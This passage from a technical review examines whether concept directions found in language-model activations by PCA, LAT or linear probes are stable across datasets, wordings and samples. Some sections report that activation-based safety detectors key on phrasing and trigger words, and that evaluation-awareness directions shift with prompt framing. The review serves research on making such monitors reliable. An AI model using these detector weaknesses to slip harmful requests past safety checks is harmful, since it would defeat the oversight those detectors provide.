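| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 0.617 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 0.244 |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 0.669 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 0.711 |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 0.720 |
| RFM directions combined by linear regression | 93.7 | 84.6 | 0.721 |

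LAT was about 15 percentage points behind both linear methods on the original task with a single layer, but it beat both on the transfer task. A direction fitted closely to question answering may depend on details absent elsewhere, whereas a high-variance direction may be cruder but more general.

The transfer result is weaker evidence for that explanation than the accuracies suggest. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that logistic regression correctly flagged only about 5% of all the texts as hallucinations, compared with about 17% for both LAT and linear regression. Its low accuracy could come from a badly placed threshold, and the direction might have transferred well. An AUC would settle the question. LAT also beat linear regression by only 1.5 points, and linear regression on all layers beat LAT by 3.9 points.

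LAT's performance varied widely on other datasets. Its F1 for detecting untruthful responses was 0.850, against 0.887 for linear regression. For toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset, it was 0.160 against 0.648. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for agents, LAT scored higher than logistic regression in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.667 against 0.564) but far lower in Gemma-2-9B (0.034 against 0.736). These swings are unsurprising if PCA selects whatever varies most, because the largest source of variation can differ between models.

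The difference of means, the simplest supervised method, may also transfer well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared it with logistic regression on medical questions in several styles of writing. The two methods performed similarly in every style but one, where the difference of means was better in all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUC.

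### A direction between safe and unsafe text

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models Activation*, use LDA to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. For each domain, such as finance or social media, they take 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and compute the LDA direction at every layer. They score 100 further prompts along each direction and choose the layer with the highest AUC. They then train a logistic regression or a support vector machine, another linear classifier, on the activations from that layer.

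With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was about 0.99 for finance and between 0.79 and 0.83 for three kinds of social media. Toxicity was hardest, with F1 levelling off in the low to middle 0.70s on a dataset of implicit hate speech, even for the best models. If half of those texts were toxic, labelling all of them toxic would give an F1 of 0.67. Ermellino and colleagues attribute the poor result to the scarcity of explicit verbal cues in these texts, which suggests that such cues contribute to the high scores elsewhere.

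The "single direction" in the title is a direction for one domain. Ermellino and colleagues fit a new one for each domain and each language because, they argue, safety means different things in different settings. Any linear classifier reduces an embedding to one coordinate, so its success shows that one direction is enough for classification within that domain. It doesn't show that fraud and hate speech lie along the same direction, or that removing the direction would remove the information.

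### Is there a reason to use PCA?

In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to claims about the work of Zou and colleagues. He argued that the natural alternative to their method is a linear classifier on the activations, a long-established technique, and that their paper does not show much improvement over it. Where the paper compares the two, he wrote, the classifier detects the concept just as well, though he cautioned that a single experiment is limited evidence. He also doubted that the new method succeeds in many cases where ordinary classifiers fail.

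The later comparisons mostly support him. The classifier does much better on AxBench and HaluEval. LAT's results on the transfer task, and on AgentHarm in one Llama model, are the kind of exception he asked for, but the effects are small or inconsistent.

Greenblatt conceded that LAT might need fewer examples and that it can work without labels. He considered the second advantage mostly nominal, because someone must still build a dataset in which the concept is the main source of variation, which is much like labelling it. His point is strongest for matched pairs, since a researcher who writes polite and impolite versions of a text must decide which is which. It is weaker for a large collection of existing texts. Lu and colleagues, for example, did not have to decide in advance that distance from the assistant persona would be the main difference among 275 roles.

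The argument from scarce labels has a mathematical basis. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 entries, the gap is 2 along one axis, and the variance within each class is 0.25 along every axis. With ten polite and ten rude texts, sampling noise adds a random vector to the estimated gap, with an expected squared length of

4,096 × 0.25 × (1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 205.

The squared length of the true gap is only 4. The estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.14 with the politeness axis and classifies about 61% of new texts correctly. Suppose the researcher also has 10,000 unlabelled texts, half of them polite. A standard approximation for PCA in many dimensions gives the first component a cosine of about 0.94 with the politeness axis. After the researcher uses the 20 labels to set its sign, this component classifies about 97% of new texts correctly.

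This result would not hold if a single style axis had a variance of 3, because that axis would become the first component. Small samples also work better with real embeddings than in this example, since the variance of real embeddings is concentrated in fewer directions. In AxBench, the difference of means did very well with only 144 examples per concept. PCA thus has an advantage when there are very few labels and plenty of unlabelled texts, and the concept already dominates the variance of those texts.

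Noisy labels are a weaker reason to use PCA. If annotators mislabel a random 20% of texts in two equally common classes, the expected difference of means shrinks from g to 0.6g but keeps its direction, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many texts for the same precision. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the direction. If annotators tend to call long messages polite, every supervised estimator will be biased towards length. PCA avoids that error because it doesn't use the labels, but the components it finds may still reflect length.

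A researcher can also combine the two approaches by keeping many principal components and training a classifier on the coordinates. PCA then removes the directions with the least variance, and the classifier uses the labels to choose among the rest. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) did this with 100 components. In 12 comparisons for one of its probes, performance with and without PCA differed by at most 0.006. Information about the label survived the reduction to 100 components, but it might not survive a reduction to one or two.

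### Linear and nonlinear detectors

Premise 1 is that a difference in the concept moves embeddings in roughly the same linear directions across texts. If the concept were strongly curved or tangled in the embedding space, a nonlinear detector should clearly outperform a linear one.

In Beaglehole and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the RFM and linear methods that use the labels was small. On a single layer, the RFM was slightly less accurate than linear regression on HaluEval, at 91.6% against 92.0%. With all layers, it beat linear regression by 0.9 points and logistic regression by 0.3. Its largest advantage was 3.4 points over linear regression, on the transfer task with a single layer, but combining layers reduced the best RFM version's lead to 0.6. On toxicity and harm, the RFM did better in some comparisons and worse in others. Using labels to find the direction made far more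 difference than allowing nonlinearity.

Two other papers also found no advantage for nonlinear classifiers over linear ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) trained a small neural network and a logistic regression on each of 175 concepts, with 100 to 4,000 examples per concept. The network had a slightly lower average AUC at every training-set size, but both averages were above 0.99, which left almost no room for a nonlinear method to do better. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies representations of images, found no statistically significant difference between linear and nonlinear classifiers on the two datasets where it tested for one. PCA and LAT scored well below both types of classifier.

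A third comparison appears to favour linear methods even more, but it is harder to interpret. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) tested four models on sentences from company reports and news, labelled for environmental, social or governance content. Linear probes were more accurate than RFM concept vectors in every comparison. This may be due to how the methods combined layers, since the probe used a trained combination of all layers and the RFM score was a plain average of cosines over layers. In nine of twelve cases, the first RFM direction alone was more accurate than an equally weighted average over the top five.

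A linear classifier can succeed under a weaker condition than premise 1. Suppose that making one text polite moves its embedding by (2, 3), and making another polite moves it by (2, −3). A classifier can detect both changes from their shared movement along the first axis, even though the cosine between them is −0.38. Pair differences test the premise more directly. *Geometric Evolution Maps* finds that the difference of means and PCA on differences nearly agree. This is consistent with a shared shift that is larger than any other single source of variation among the differences, at least for 17 concepts and carefully matched texts.

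The evidence therefore supports premise 1 within a dataset, where one direction usually captures nearly everything a flexible classifier can find. The support is weaker across datasets. Linear regression on the best layer fell from 92.0% to 78.6% when Beaglehole and colleagues moved it from question answering to general hallucinations, although the two tasks may also differ in difficulty. For safety, Ermellino and colleagues' separate directions do not show whether the domains share a single direction.

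## Sensitivity to phrasing and style

A direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones in one dataset may depend on how that dataset phrases them. Premise 5 requires other wordings to yield the same subspace. In published tests, agreement between wordings ranges from nearly perfect to weak. It seems to depend largely on whether the wording creates the contrast between the two classes or merely surrounds it.

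### How wording enters the vector

An embedding can reflect a text's grammatical form, formality and language as well as its content. If most harmful examples are instructions ("Write a guide to …") and most harmless ones are questions, the first principal component may simply separate instructions from questions.

Length has an additional effect when researchers average vectors over tokens. If the same ten-token template surrounds every text, it supplies half the vectors in the average for a ten-token text but only a tenth for a 90-token text. Any difference between template vectors and text vectors then becomes a difference between short and long texts.

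The token position at which activations are read also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) read activations from GLM-Z1-9B, an open model, just before and just after a short marker that opens the model's reasoning. For the same prompts, the average cosine between the two vectors was only 0.645. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy. At the same layer, the harmful-intent direction from the last token was nearly at right angles to the directions from taking the maximum over all tokens, and removing the last-token direction left the others essentially intact.

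Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared three reading positions in one Llama model: the last token, the mean over tokens and a learned weighting of tokens. The best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

### Confounds and constituents

A stylistic feature is a confound if it correlates with the label in the examples but is not part of what the label means, and a constituent if it is part of that meaning. Both produce the same correlation in the data, so telling them apart depends on what the concept means. One test is to change the feature, keep the rest of the text, and ask readers whether the label still applies.

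Most features of style are confounds when measuring safety. A request for help breaking into someone's email account is equally harmful whether it is phrased as a question, an order or a formal letter, so a safety score that changes with the wording alone is measuring something other than safety.

Politeness is harder because words such as "please" and "could you" are part of what makes a text polite, so removing them from a request should lower its politeness score. Their effect also depends on context. The rating instructions in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) treat "please" as softening a request, especially in the middle of a sentence, but as a possible sign of a command at the start. A direction that responds to "please" the same way in every position would score some of these requests incorrectly.

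A writer can't always change a politeness marker without changing the content. *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing* (2020) notes that deleting "just" almost always leaves the meaning intact, but deleting "could you" from "could you clarify?" makes the meaning ambiguous. Length is mostly a confound. Indirect requests usually need more words than direct ones, but adding irrelevant words doesn't make a request politer.

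Labels can also give the markers too much weight. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts generally agreed with a language model's judgements of explicit cues such as "thank you", but thought the model often gave too much credit to hedges and to phrases such as "could you". If a model with this bias labelled the examples, it would label text as polite just because it contained the markers, and a supervised direction fitted to those labels would reproduce the mistake.

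### A crossed test

One can test whether a safety score measures harm or tone by varying the two independently. The table gives invented scores for four requests on the same subject, where a higher score is supposed to mean a safer text.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Could you please tell me how to reset my email password?" Score: 5 | "Could you please tell me how to get into my neighbour's email?" Score: 4 |
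| Rude | "Tell me how to reset my email password, and don't waste my time." Score: 1 | "Tell me how to get into my neighbour's email, and don't waste my time." Score: −2 |

The main effect of content is the average difference between the harmless and harmful requests:

((5 − 4) + (1 − (−2))) / 2 = 2.

The main effect of tone is the average difference between the polite and rude requests:

((5 − 1) + (4 − (−2))) / 2 = 5.

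On average, changing the tone moves this "safety" score two and a half times as far as changing the content. The polite request to get into a neighbour's email scores 4, while the rude but harmless request scores 1. Harmful content lowers the score by 1 in the polite texts and by 3 in the rude ones, so the two factors also interact.

An ordinary evaluation could easily miss this sensitivity to tone. Suppose 90% of the harmless test texts are polite and 90% of the harmful ones are rude. With these scores, the AUC is 0.99, and a threshold halfway between the class averages classifies 90% of the texts correctly. If all four combinations of tone and harmfulness are equally common, the AUC falls to 0.75 and the same threshold classifies only half the texts correctly.

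A real test would need many subjects and several wordings for each combination, since one insulting phrase may have an unusual effect. The ratio between the main effects also depends on how rude and how harmful the texts are, but tone should have almost no effect on a safety score, whatever the ratio.

Averaging the differences between embeddings in the same way gives a content vector and a tone vector. The dot product of each vector with the safety direction equals the corresponding main effect on the signed coordinate. A researcher can therefore tell whether the score changes with tone because the direction is poorly chosen or because the model represents tone and harm along overlapping directions.

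Test texts cannot cover every combination of politeness and its features, because no text can be polite without any of the features that make it so. A researcher can still test one marker at a time, such as "please", by collecting texts with and without it among both those that readers judge polite and those they judge rude. "Please do your job for once" contains the marker but is rude, so a good politeness score should rank it low.

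*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) crossed harmful or safe content with a "follow" or neutral framing, and fitted a direction to the interaction between content and framing in the activations of gpt-oss-20B, an open model. On new questions about finance, the average interaction along this direction was 24.7 (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 39.7). Its size depended heavily on the wording, at 34.7 for one template in the breakdown and 14.8 for the other. The direction also transferred to questions about sports, where the two templates again differed by a factor of about two.

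### Wording in safety and toxicity detectors

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much safety detectors depend on phrasing. They trained support vector machines to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using last-token activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

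The detectors flagged 63–92% of the new prompts, although these were harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts, the detectors correctly passed 83–100% of them. In another test, they wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned instructional patterns and trigger words instead of harm, and both count as confounds under the readers' test.

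The false alarms are strong evidence for this conclusion, but the paraphrasing result is weaker evidence. Similar detectors missed 57–100% of the harmful prompts in two datasets they had not been trained on, so they tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. Paraphrasing may have produced the right answer only because it made the prompts unfamiliar. Separating these explanations would require paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too.

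The problem affects PCA as well as these supervised classifiers. In Wang and colleagues' PCA plots, the harmless rewritten prompts clustered with the harmful originals, which suggests that the leading components followed the form of the request. Yet when the same models were asked directly whether prompts were safe, at least 96.5% of their answers were correct on every dataset, so they could distinguish a prompt's harmfulness from its form. This is a reason to ask about the concept in the prompt template, as linear artificial tomography does.

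Changing the layer did not help much. Detectors trained on the first, middle and last layers all lost more than half their accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

Toxicity depends on wording more than safety does but less than politeness does, because insults often make a text toxic, but a text can quote an insult without being toxic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) predicted the scores of a linear toxicity classifier from a small set of features in a model's early layers, most of them tied to particular words. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at the tenth. This shows that the classifier relies heavily on vocabulary, but not that it is wrong to do so, since some of those words may be part of what makes a text toxic. Texts that quote abuse, and hateful texts without abusive words, would better test whether the classifier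 can detect toxicity when vocabulary is a poor guide.

There seems to be no comparable published test for a politeness subspace. The comparison with readers' ratings proposed earlier would be one.

### When the wording creates the contrast

The detectors' errors are in their scores, but Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how far the direction itself moves. The study used evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute the direction for this concept as the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use.

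Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into all 36 possible pairs around identical task texts. In ten open models, directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Using the last token instead of an average over tokens gave a similar result.

Even 0.37 overstates the kind of agreement that premise 5 requires, because some of the pairs share one framing. According to Noël's breakdown, 27% of the variance of the directions is common to all the framings. Two researchers who each wrote both framings from scratch could therefore expect a cosine of about 0.27 between their directions, or an angle of 74 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the researchers' directions would share a component, but it would be a minor part of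 each. Directions from a less varied set of framings would probably agree better.

The choice of framing also changed the sign of the correlation between a model's score and its size. Noël used each direction to score four Qwen models, and the correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Correlations over four models are normally unreliable, but the slope for a given pair stayed much the same when Noël used different test items, so noise in the items does not explain the disagreement between pairs.

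High scores on the test set were also poor evidence that a direction represented evaluation awareness. A classifier using only word counts separated the set with an AUC of 0.993, and it did equally well on the harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to find refusal directions. Noël also built directions from randomly reversed labels, which should contain nothing about evaluation. These directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the published statistic takes the best result over all layers. Researchers should therefore compare any new direction with meaningless ones scored the same way.

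*From Stories to Features* reports almost the opposite result, with concept directions that changed little between prompt formats. It computed directions for 1,036 concepts, each from 1,000 pairs of stories, using five prompt formats. The average cosines between directions for the same concept in different formats were about 0.92 to 0.97.

The results probably differ because the two experiments put the contrast in different parts of the text. In Noël's experiment, only the framing distinguishes the two classes, so changing it changes the contrast. In the story experiment, both stories in a pair have the same prompt around them, so subtracting the averages cancels most of the prompt's effect. Stability across these surrounding prompts does not show that a direction would remain stable if the stories were rewritten.

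The stories cover five languages and ten genres, and two language models wrote them. Directions computed without one language still separated the two kinds of story in that language, with a median AUC of at least 0.997. The median AUC was at least 0.999 for an omitted genre and at least 0.993 for an omitted writer model. This is good evidence that a concept score can carry over to unfamiliar styles, though all the stories came from the same kind of automated instructions.

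Two other papers report some stability across phrasings. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted transformations that describe how a change of prompt alters a model's activations. Transformations fitted on three paraphrases of a prompt largely predicted the effect of the original wording at most layers. In LLaVA, a model that also processes images, earlier layers were more sensitive to phrasing. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested PCA directions in vision-language-action models, which control robots. Directions for the same concept from different templates were much closer to each other than directions for different concepts were. This closeness is enough to tell concepts apart, but not enough to satisfy premise 5.

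### Form and style in the leading components

When the examples vary widely in form, the first components of ordinary PCA are likely to capture that variation. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts expressing 18 reasoning concepts, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Each concept appears in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps, with three examples in each form.

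In five models, the distance between texts correlated more strongly with a difference in form (0.43–0.53) than with a difference in concept, where the correlation peaked at 0.10–0.20. The activations for each concept were then averaged over all forms, and PCA was run on the 18 averages. Within the top ten components, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32–0.37, while the correlation with form fell to 0.12 in GPT-2 XL and below 0.06 in the other models. PCA on the averages for each form had the opposite effect, with correlations of about 0.63 for form and almost zero for concept.

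In the balanced design, every concept has the same number of texts in every form, so the average effect of form is the same in all 18 concept averages and disappears when PCA centres them. Form could still affect the scores if the form and concept directions overlapped, but the low correlations with form show that they overlapped very little here.

The concept directions also worked for concepts that Yuan and Su had left out when estimating them. But Yuan and Su did not leave out any whole form, so the experiment does not show how the subspace would treat a seventh form. The forms also differ from each other much more than a polite email differs from a blunt one, so ordinary stylistic variation may dominate less.

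Style can dominate even when every text answers the same prompt. *Sampling Reveals Style* applies PCA to 30 responses to one prompt and compares the resulting axes with the stylistic controls people listed as desirable for each of 20 prompts. With its best model, Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a listed control. With an older DeepSeek chat model, 35.3% matched, because formatting and structure dominated the top two components. PCA on sentence embeddings of the responses mostly found length and overlapping vocabulary, and 38.4% of its axes matched.

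The same procedure can find tone in one model and layout in another. The matches also depend on the automatic labels. The experiment did not control for length, so an axis labelled "formality" may partly measure response length.

Style may instead appear in the smaller components. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, analysed how safety training shifted the activations of a Llama model. They fitted a linear map to the shift and extracted its main directions. The dominant direction tracked refusal, while smaller ones tracked framings such as role-play and hypothetical narrative. If a safety subspace includes such components, a text may have a longer projection onto it merely because the text is fictional.

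### Language outside a language subspace

If wording is a nuisance, an obvious response is to estimate a subspace for it and project it out. Punglia and colleagues' main experiment shows how difficult that can be for language. They used mathematics problems in 11 languages, so the same content was available in every language, and compared four subspaces:

- The first came from the average activation for each language.
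- For the second, they subtracted the average of each problem's 11 versions from each version, scaled the remainders to equal length and applied PCA.
- The third came from ordinary PCA on the activations without language labels.
- The fourth was random.

One experiment compared how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lay in each subspace, as a share of the difference's squared length. On problems from a separate test collection, ten directions from the language averages captured 24–45% of the difference at the layers where that share was lowest, depending on the model. The subspace from the within-problem method captured 30–46%. Ordinary PCA captured more than the language averages in two of the four models, so much of the translation difference lies along directions where activations already vary a lot.

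Punglia and colleagues then removed each subspace and tried to identify the language. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a classifier trained before the removal. Random guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | Language averages removed | Within-problem directions removed | Ordinary PCA removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
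| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

After the removal, the old classifier usually failed, but a newly trained one reached 100% accuracy in every case in the table. Even removing 100 directions left the language almost perfectly identifiable. A drop in the old classifier's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the approach used by Punglia and colleagues has removed a feature of wording from the embedding.

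A concept score requires only that a change of language does not move texts along the concept direction; the embedding can still contain information about the language. The story directions could separate concepts in an unfamiliar language even though the activations presumably still contained such information.

### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Matched pairs are the most common precaution, but they do not remove factors that occur together with the concept in the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that such factors may contaminate the direction. Two researchers can each build perfectly matched pairs for politeness and still get different directions if one adds "please" and the other makes the requests indirect. Close matching can also create false confidence. In Noël's design, a single task was enough to recover the direction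 for a pair of framings with a cosine of 0.99, yet the direction changed greatly when the framings changed.

Using several templates addresses this more directly. Suppose two directions from independent wordings have a cosine of c, and a researcher averages the directions from k wordings. If the wordings differ at random around a shared component, two such averages will have an expected cosine of about

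c / (c + (1 − c)/k).

With c = 0.27, as in Noël's data, ten wordings give about 0.79, and reaching 0.90 takes about 24. More tasks in the same wording would barely help. For the separate purpose of comparing models, Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough under generous assumptions.

The average converges only to what these wordings have in common. If one person writes all 24, their habits remain in it, and researchers with different habits may still get a different average. A direction that averaging has made robust to wording may also be weaker in any particular wording. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two ways of building vectors for concepts such as antonyms. One kind of vector had stronger effects when the question format stayed the same, while the other was more consistent across formats.

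Balancing style across the labels removes the correlation that misleads supervised methods. If half the harmless examples and half the harmful ones are polite, the difference of class means no longer includes the average effect of tone. Ordinary PCA on the pooled texts may still find tone as its first component, because balancing does not reduce the variance that tone causes. Balancing also cannot separate directions that overlap in the model. If harmlessness moves an embedding by (2, 0) and politeness moves it by (1, 3), a balanced dataset gives the correct harmlessness direction, (1, 0), but a polite text still scores 1 higher than an equally harmless rude one. Researchers can balance only the features they think of. When the concept being measured is politeness itself, balancing "please" across the labels would remove part of the concept.

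The fourth remedy is to write several versions of each item and subtract the item's average, as Punglia and colleagues did with translations. This removes the subject matter but not the random differences between versions. Suppose politeness moves each text by 1 or −1 along one axis, and wording varies independently between versions along another, with a variance of 3. With one polite and one rude version per message, subtracting the message's average leaves a variance of 1 for politeness and 1.5 for wording, so the first principal component is still wording. If the researcher writes two polite and two rude versions and averages each pair before subtracting, the variance from wording falls to 0.75 and the first component is politeness.

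The calculation assumes that the differences in wording are unrelated to politeness, which is false if every polite version is longer.

None of these remedies by itself shows that another researcher would find the same subspace. A researcher could test this by holding out whole families of wordings, estimating a second subspace from them, and measuring the angle between the two subspaces. For politeness, one family might use thanks and apologies and the other indirect requests. If the two directions differ, politeness may have several parts, with each family containing only some of them. A subspace with more than one dimension could then include both directions, if the examples contain both kinds.

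## Sensitivity to the choice of examples and the number of components

Premise 5 can fail even when every researcher uses the same wording. Two people who each draw 200 texts from the same collection will get different components, and the smaller components usually differ most. In simple cases, one can calculate the size of this sampling error.

### A few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions

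A covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 200 texts provide only 819,200 numbers from which to estimate them. PCA finds the direction along which the sample varies most. With so many directions available, the sample will vary a lot along some of them by chance.

The spiked-covariance model describes this effect for the simplest kind of data. The variance is 1 along every axis except the concept axis, where it is 1 + t. The number t is the signal strength, and γ = d/n is the number of dimensions per text. When d and n are both large, the first component carries information about the concept axis only if t exceeds √γ. Its squared cosine with that axis is then

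(1 − γ/t²) / (1 + γ/t).

With d = 4,096, t = 10 and 200 texts, γ is 20.48 and the squared cosine is (1 − 0.205)/(1 + 2.048) ≈ 0.26, so the cosine is about 0.51. The table gives results for other sample sizes. The last column assumes that half the texts are polite and half rude, with a threshold halfway between the two averages.

| Texts | Cosine with the concept axis | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
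| 40 | About 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.34 | 86% |
| 200 | 0.51 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 99.9% |

A signal of 10 is strong. It puts the polite and rude averages about 6.3 standard deviations apart, so classifying texts along the true axis would mislabel fewer than one in a thousand. Even so, the first component computed from 200 texts is 59 degrees away from that axis.

That component still classifies 95% of new texts correctly, so high accuracy does not show that a researcher has found the concept's direction. If a second researcher draws another 200 texts, the errors in the two components will be nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the components will be only about 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26, although both classify well.

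These figures illustrate the effect but cannot be used to predict its size in a language model, because real activations are not isotropic. A small sample gives better estimates of the leading components when a few directions hold most of the variance. But if length or style accounts for most of that variance, adding more texts will not make the concept the first component.

Measurements on real activations are more encouraging, at least for the difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed this difference for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, using random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most behaviours, its cosine similarity to the direction computed from the full set of 500 pairs exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

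The full set includes the subsets, however, so the direction from a subset shares some of its noise with the direction from the full set. If the noise is independent between pairs, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100. Braun also found that the direction settled with fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer.

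### Directions with similar variance

PCA can also mix two real directions when their variances are close. Suppose formality and politeness vary along separate axes, with variances of 4 and 3.6. In a sample of 200 texts, the two coordinates will be slightly correlated by chance, and their sample covariance has a standard deviation of √(4 × 3.6/200) ≈ 0.27. If the sample variances are still 4 and 3.6, a covariance of 0.27 turns the first component about 27 degrees from formality towards politeness. If the variance of politeness were 1 instead of 3.6, the same calculation would give less than 3 degrees.

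The rotation is large when the gap between the two eigenvalues is small compared with the chance covariance. The components can also change order. If the coordinates are normally distributed, politeness would have the larger sample variance in nearly a quarter of such samples, and one researcher's first component would then mostly resemble another's second.

The plane that contains both axes is much more stable if the third eigenvalue is well below 3.6. Ending a subspace at a wide gap in the eigenvalues is therefore safer than ending it between two that are close together. When the eigenvalues within a subspace are similar, researchers should compare whole subspaces rather than interpret each component separately.

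### Imbalance, outliers and narrow topics

An unbalanced sample weakens the signal because the gap between the class averages contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of polite texts. If only a tenth of the texts in the spiked example are polite, t falls from 10 to 3.6. This is below √γ, which is 4.5 for 200 texts, so the first component carries no information about politeness even though 20 of the texts are polite. With the same share of polite texts, PCA would need more than 316 texts to recover any of the direction.

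One unusual text can also determine the first component. A text at distance R from the average adds R²/n to the variance along its own direction. In the balanced example, the largest eigenvalue is about 33 when n is 200. A text twice as far from the average as the others would add about 82, so the first component would be the direction of that text. Scaling every vector to the same length, as LAT does with its differences, limits this influence. Rerunning PCA without the most extreme texts would show whether they had determined the component.

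If every example is an office email, subject matter varies less, so politeness is more likely to be the first principal component. But the resulting direction may not apply to conversations between friends. Collecting more emails would not fix this, since it would only give a more precise estimate of how politeness appears in emails.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) makes the same distinction for concept activation vectors, directions taken from linear classifiers that separate examples of a concept from random examples. Adding concept examples generally made the direction more stable, but the paper warns that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

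### Three sources of examples for truthfulness

Zou and colleagues tested how much the source of the examples matters for a truthfulness direction. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, in the version where a model must pick the one true answer from a list. They estimated LAT directions from three sets of examples:

- Set 1 had 50 questions from a science benchmark, with another 25 to choose the sign and layer.
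- Set 2 had five question-and-answer pairs that a Llama model had written, with another five to choose the sign and layer.
- Set 3 had six standard example questions, each with a true answer and a false one from the same model. These six also served to choose the sign and layer.

The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of a prompt that asks the model how truthful each answer is.

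| Llama 2 chat model | Prompt | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13 billion | 50.3 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 59.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Average | 47.2 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 60.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the similar results demonstrate "the consistency of the model's internal concept of truthfulness". The averages differ by at most 3.9 points, which is good evidence that LAT does not depend on one lucky source of examples. It is weaker evidence for a single concept direction, because different directions can perform equally well. Braun found that seven types of training prompt produced steering vectors with clearly different directions but similar overall effects. Measuring the cosines between the three truthfulness directions would test more directly whether they represent a single direction.

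The results are less reassuring for the 13-billion-parameter model, where LAT with the science questions did slightly worse than the prompt. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 trials with different random selections of these questions. Two random selections from the same benchmark would therefore differ by about five points on average, more than the difference between the sources.

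For the six standard questions, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points. But every trial used the same six questions, so this does not show how well six others would have worked. The choice of layer had a larger effect. Accuracy for this set was 64.2% at the highest-scoring layer and 54.2% at the layer chosen using the examples.

### Unfamiliar speakers and unfamiliar harms

Examples may also come from only some of the classes that a concept includes. The three-way data split that Naowarat and colleagues used to measure retention and leakage can expose this problem, because the subspace and the classifiers come from separate examples. Earlier work on removing concepts often used the same data for both. When the data are shared, LEACE has no leakage by construction, so the result cannot show whether the subspace generalises.

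Their speech experiment used HuBERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers. They studied the speaker's identity and the speech sound. The same 39 sounds appeared in every part of the data, but the 40 speakers used to compute the subspace did not appear in the recordings used for the classifiers.

For speech sounds, LEACE's subspace retained nearly all the available information, with an accuracy of 82.6% against 87.8% on the full vectors. For speakers, it reached 48.9% against 79.9%. Centroid PCA did much worse, at 18.1%, though still better than a random subspace, at 7.5%. The directions that distinguish one group of 40 people are evidently not the best for distinguishing another.

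Adding more speakers helped only a little. With 1,172 speakers and a subspace of the same size, retention rose to 60.9%, and leakage was still 39.7%. Enlarging the subspace to 700 dimensions raised retention to 79.0% and cut leakage to 3.7%. This larger subspace captured the speaker information because it included over 90% of the model's dimensions and so kept nearly all the information in the vectors. A classifier could identify speech sounds from it almost as well as from the full vectors.

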